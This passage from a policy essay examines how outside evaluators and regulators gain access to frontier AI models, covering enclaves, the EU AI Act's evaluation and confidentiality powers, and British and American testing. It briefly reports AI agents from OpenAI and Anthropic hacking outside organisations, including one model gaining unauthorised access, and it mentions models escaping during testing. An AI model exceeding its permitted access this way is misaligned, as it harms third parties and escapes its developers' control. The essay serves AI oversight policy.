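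Developers have their own reasons to improve this hardware. The research organisation RAND strongly recommends enclave-type protection for models that need defending against the most capable attackers, according to Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the AI safety group FAR.AI, adds that proof of which model is running would help developers detect tampering by their own staff. If developers install the technology for these purposes, evaluators could use it at little extra cost.

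### Following up an unexpected result

Approving each program before it runs suits a fixed test but not an open-ended investigation, and the same is true of a list of permitted searches in a data room. If each approval took two days and each question depended on the previous answer, an evaluator could ask roughly three questions in a week.

The interface proposed for ICML could help if the developer approved a set of operations once and let the evaluator combine them freely within an output limit. The evaluator could then record activations, notice something odd and examine another layer within minutes. The developer would have to review the operations carefully, because operations that are harmless individually might reveal a secret when combined, just as two averages can reveal one customer's price.

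The evaluator could also put an AI investigator, like the one Sheshadri and colleagues built, into the enclave. It could follow thousands of leads without waiting for approvals, and no intermediate results would leave the enclave. It would then write a page of findings, which a third party would check for secrets short enough to fit on the page. Because an AI investigator can make mistakes, the enclave should save an encrypted log of its work. Two people from different organisations should each hold half of the key, so that they could open the log together if the developer disputed the findings.

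Enclaves are most useful for weights and training data, which a program can examine. METR's interviews at Anthropic and its comparison of public and private reports relied on people reading documents and asking questions, which an evaluator would still have to do in the developer's offices.

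## What public authorities can demand to see

A developer must agree to put its model in an enclave, and the other AI arrangements of 2026 also depended on consent. OpenAI picked the training run that METR could examine, and Anthropic called off METR's check on its computing power. Nobody could order either company to do otherwise. Competition authorities and drug regulators can demand information without relying on a company's goodwill. The European Union now has comparable powers over AI, while Britain and the United States still rely mostly on companies' consent.

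### Documents first, then the model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, and places extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

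The Commission can start by asking for documents. *Article 91*, as reproduced by RGPD, lets it request the records that the Act requires developers to keep, and any additional information it needs to judge whether they comply. This power is broad enough that the Commission could probably request the unredacted METR report that Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee, if it thought it needed it.

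The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this for it. The AI Office must first consult a board of member state representatives. It can then evaluate the model if the documents were not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. Investigating a systemic risk doesn't require the AI Office to suspect the developer of anything. This makes the article better suited to open-ended evaluation than a competition case is, since a competition case starts from a defined accusation.

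A developer that refuses access or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, about ten times what Altice finally owed for gun-jumping.

The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the EU market before it has finished investigating, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This is the closest it comes to the FDA's power to refuse approval, but AI developers, unlike drug companies, don't need approval before they start selling.

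In return, Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, including source code. The duty has exceptions taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). Unlike the American laws that protect drug files, Article 78 doesn't specify a prison sentence for leaking.

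### Employee-level access by order

Article 92 mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The detail is in European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access that the Commission demands must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it may include:

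- the weights and the source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

This is the "employee-like access" that Altman and Amodei promised in September, except that the Commission decides how much an evaluation needs. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds, and developers may not impose constraints that seriously impede the work. Researchers spent a thousand hours reading GSK's forms one page at a time, and either rule would have helped them.

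The Commission could have access to a model's weights without receiving a copy of them. It specifies the technical means and conditions of access in each decision, so it could require its experts to work on the developer's machines.

The list doesn't mention training data, which leaves the Commission's right to see it unclear. The Commission could argue that employee-level access covers training data, since some employees can search it, or could request information about the data under Article 91. A developer might reply that the right to evaluate a model doesn't extend to the text used to train it.

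The Commission may protect the evaluators' own secrets by requiring a developer to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access. Without those logs, the developer loses a way to notice someone copying the model's abilities through mass queries. The Commission may restrict logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, so a sensible compromise would let the developer record how much text leaves the system but not what the text contains.

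### The experts the Commission can appoint

The Commission can recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. A standing list would save time, as advance approval does on a trial-data platform.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and the expert's contracts with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The rule doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but if the Commission applied it strictly, it could exclude METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all have recent agreements with OpenAI. The people best prepared to evaluate a frontier model have usually learned how by working with its developer or a competitor.

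Developers can submit reasoned objections to an expert but have no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert if an objection clearly proves the expert unsuitable, if their independence comes into serious doubt, or if they fail to protect secrets. The Commission must check experts' security arrangements before appointing them. Experts are also bound by the duty of professional secrecy in the EU's main treaty, which for EU officials continues after they leave their posts.

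The regulation covers an expert's past contracts much more fully than their future jobs. Experts must stay independent during their appointment, but nothing in the regulation stops them from joining a rival developer the week after it ends. The Commission could close this gap by including a cooling-off period, like those for clean teams, in its contracts with experts.

### A confidentiality ring for AI cases

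If the Commission intends to fine a developer, it must first send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. To defend itself, the developer may need to see evidence that the Commission collected from others, such as a rival developer's safety records or a customer's logs.

The implementing regulation never mentions competition law, but its rules for showing this evidence closely resemble the Commission's confidentiality rings and data rooms:

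1. The developer receives every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other people's secrets blacked out.
2. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see all the documents in the file without redactions, apart from the authorities' internal papers.
3. These advisers must obey terms of disclosure that forbid them to pass on the contents or use them for anything except the case.
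4. The Commission decides whether to send them the documents electronically or make them read some or all of them on its premises.
5. Within a week, the advisers can ask for a version that their client may read, or for more advisers to join them. The Commission agrees only if this is indispensable to the defence.

In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers, if disclosure would probably harm the document's owner more than it would help the defence. The Commission could use this power to protect a description of a rival's training method, or of a working method for bypassing the rival's safeguards.

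The rules on later employment are weaker than in the British hospital case, where advisers could not help with price negotiations for three years. An AI adviser who joins the accused developer or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

The regulation also leaves advisers' working conditions to each decision. It doesn't guarantee them enough time, suitable software or the right to take full notes, and it gives no role to a Hearing Officer. If the conditions were inadequate, the developer could complain to the EU's courts, as UPS did about the economic model it never saw, but probably only after being fined.

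Secret test questions could cause a similar dispute. Suppose the Commission's experts tested a model with questions they wanted to reuse on the next one, and found that it helped with a cyberattack. The developer could hardly contest the finding without knowing the questions. The Commission could reasonably show them to the developer's outside technical experts, on the Commission's premises, so that the developer could respond without its training staff seeing them.

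The regulation's procedure for secrecy claims is similar to the one drug companies face. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object, and the Commission can then set a date for disclosure at least a week later. These deadlines would be a good model for an evaluator negotiating with a developer over a report.

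The public may learn little from an evaluation. Neither Article 92 of the AI Act nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the results, and its experts can't reveal secrets on their own initiative. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes this as a feature of the whole law. Sensitive information goes to small audiences bound by confidentiality, while the public gets information such as a summary of the training content. An expert appointed by the Commission could therefore have more access to a model than METR had at OpenAI but be allowed to disclose less about it.

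### What counts as "appropriate" access

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's code of practice or by other means. Under the code, they keep a standard form describing each model. According to Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office may request only the items it strictly needs from this form, and whoever receives them must follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78.

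The code's safety rules also concern private evaluators, who don't have the Commission's powers. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators who monitor a model after its release should be able to use the version with the fewest safeguards and read its written reasoning. Evaluation teams should get the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), the training data and past test results, but only as appropriate to the risk and the method. The code offers three standards for what is appropriate ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), and Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

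| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model | Queries before release, with safety filters on or off; a version that doesn't refuse; written reasoning | Level 1, plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Level 2, plus full access to activations and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines |
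| Training data | Topics left out and dangerous topics left in | As level 1 | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

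They consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers, because interfaces, enclaves and contracts can control most of the security risk. They also admit that they used only public information about current access and that others may read the code differently.

The levels give a regulator something definite to ask for. But the code defines best practice by what developers already accept, so if they all gave evaluators poor access, the minimum would be low. The standard can also rise. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire study its models' internals, which may make it harder for other developers to argue that such access is experimental.

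A fixed level of access also doesn't suit every task. Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access helps a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, for example by giving deep access to the model and less information about its training. A regulator could use level 1 as a minimum and add whatever further access it needs to answer a given question.

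### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, considers misleading. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

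Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) relays an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed its requests to selected developers. Among other things, the Commission asked them what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they protect models from theft. Until then, developers had mostly chosen for themselves how to describe such arrangements.

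In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the Commission will have one of the two grounds for an evaluation.

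EU regulators may not have jurisdiction, however. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a developer is testing them. The Act's duties mainly concern models on the EU market, and OpenAI used the main model in the Hugging Face attack only internally. If courts read the Act narrowly, it won't cover internal models, just as Transluce's agreement with OpenAI keeps findings about such models out of the published report.

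The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation needed a team of six, as METR had at Anthropic, six simultaneous evaluations would occupy the whole unit. As of early December 2026, no fine or Article 92 evaluation appears to have become public.

The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An OpenAI employee who isn't free to talk to Apollo could complain to the office under the Act instead, and officials can use such complaints to decide which documents to request.

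Legal power over the EU market does not extend to every frontier model. In July, when the Commission was seeking early access for European organisations to models with advanced hacking abilities, Euronews (2026) described it as reduced to negotiating with the United States. After August, a developer that keeps its newest model out of Europe could leave the Commission in much the same position.

### Testing by invitation in Britain and the United States

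Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). This raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models. The day Semafor reported this, Anthropic promised to give "wide-ranging access" to the institute that had investigated OpenAI's security incidents, evidently METR.

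Anthropic therefore accepted outside scrutiny but chose who would provide it, which a drug company can't do. METR may have been an excellent choice, but a government that pays for a testing institute needs to know that it will have models to test. If access depends on invitations, the institute also has the same reason as a private evaluator to avoid annoying the developers who invite it.

The American testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily, and no law requires them to share secrets with it. Its staff are federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, protects any secrets developers give them, as it does those given to FDA officials.

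The centre has had other difficulties in 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials as saying that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

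Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. The move could also expose developers' secrets to more officials, and a political office has more uses for the news that a company's model failed a test. A law that made testing compulsory would therefore need to specify who outside the centre may see the results, and protect the centre's right to publish them.

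### American rules on outside evaluators

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can satisfy this rule by reporting that none were involved, since the law doesn't require it to hire outside evaluators or give them access. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation.

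The law lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the removed text for five years. These rules cover only the developer's own documents, but they would also work well for an evaluator's report. METR's readers would then at least know that the evidence Anthropic removed still existed and that an authority might one day compare it with the published conclusions.

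The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would go further and require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). But a duty to admit evaluators would not settle the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which began after the companies had invited the evaluators in. Congress would also have to decide who selects the evaluators, which records they can open and who rules on redactions, because otherwise a developer could comply while letting evaluators see very little.

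Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants common standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults, all of which the FDA has.

In September, developers promised under a voluntary White House accord to work with independent evaluators. ABC News reports that President Trump asked leading companies that month for "tremendous self-policing" in a voluntary safety pact, and that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The White House had also declined to publish a voluntary AI security framework, which more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked it to release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Developers may well keep voluntary promises, but outsiders can't check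 whether they have kept promises that haven't been published.

Some in the industry want to organise the testing themselves. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test models before release, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested that developers test each other's models. Competitors have the skills and a motive to find faults, but clean teams exist to keep confidential information from them. They would therefore have to be limited to black-box access, or send staff who had stopped working on their own company's models.
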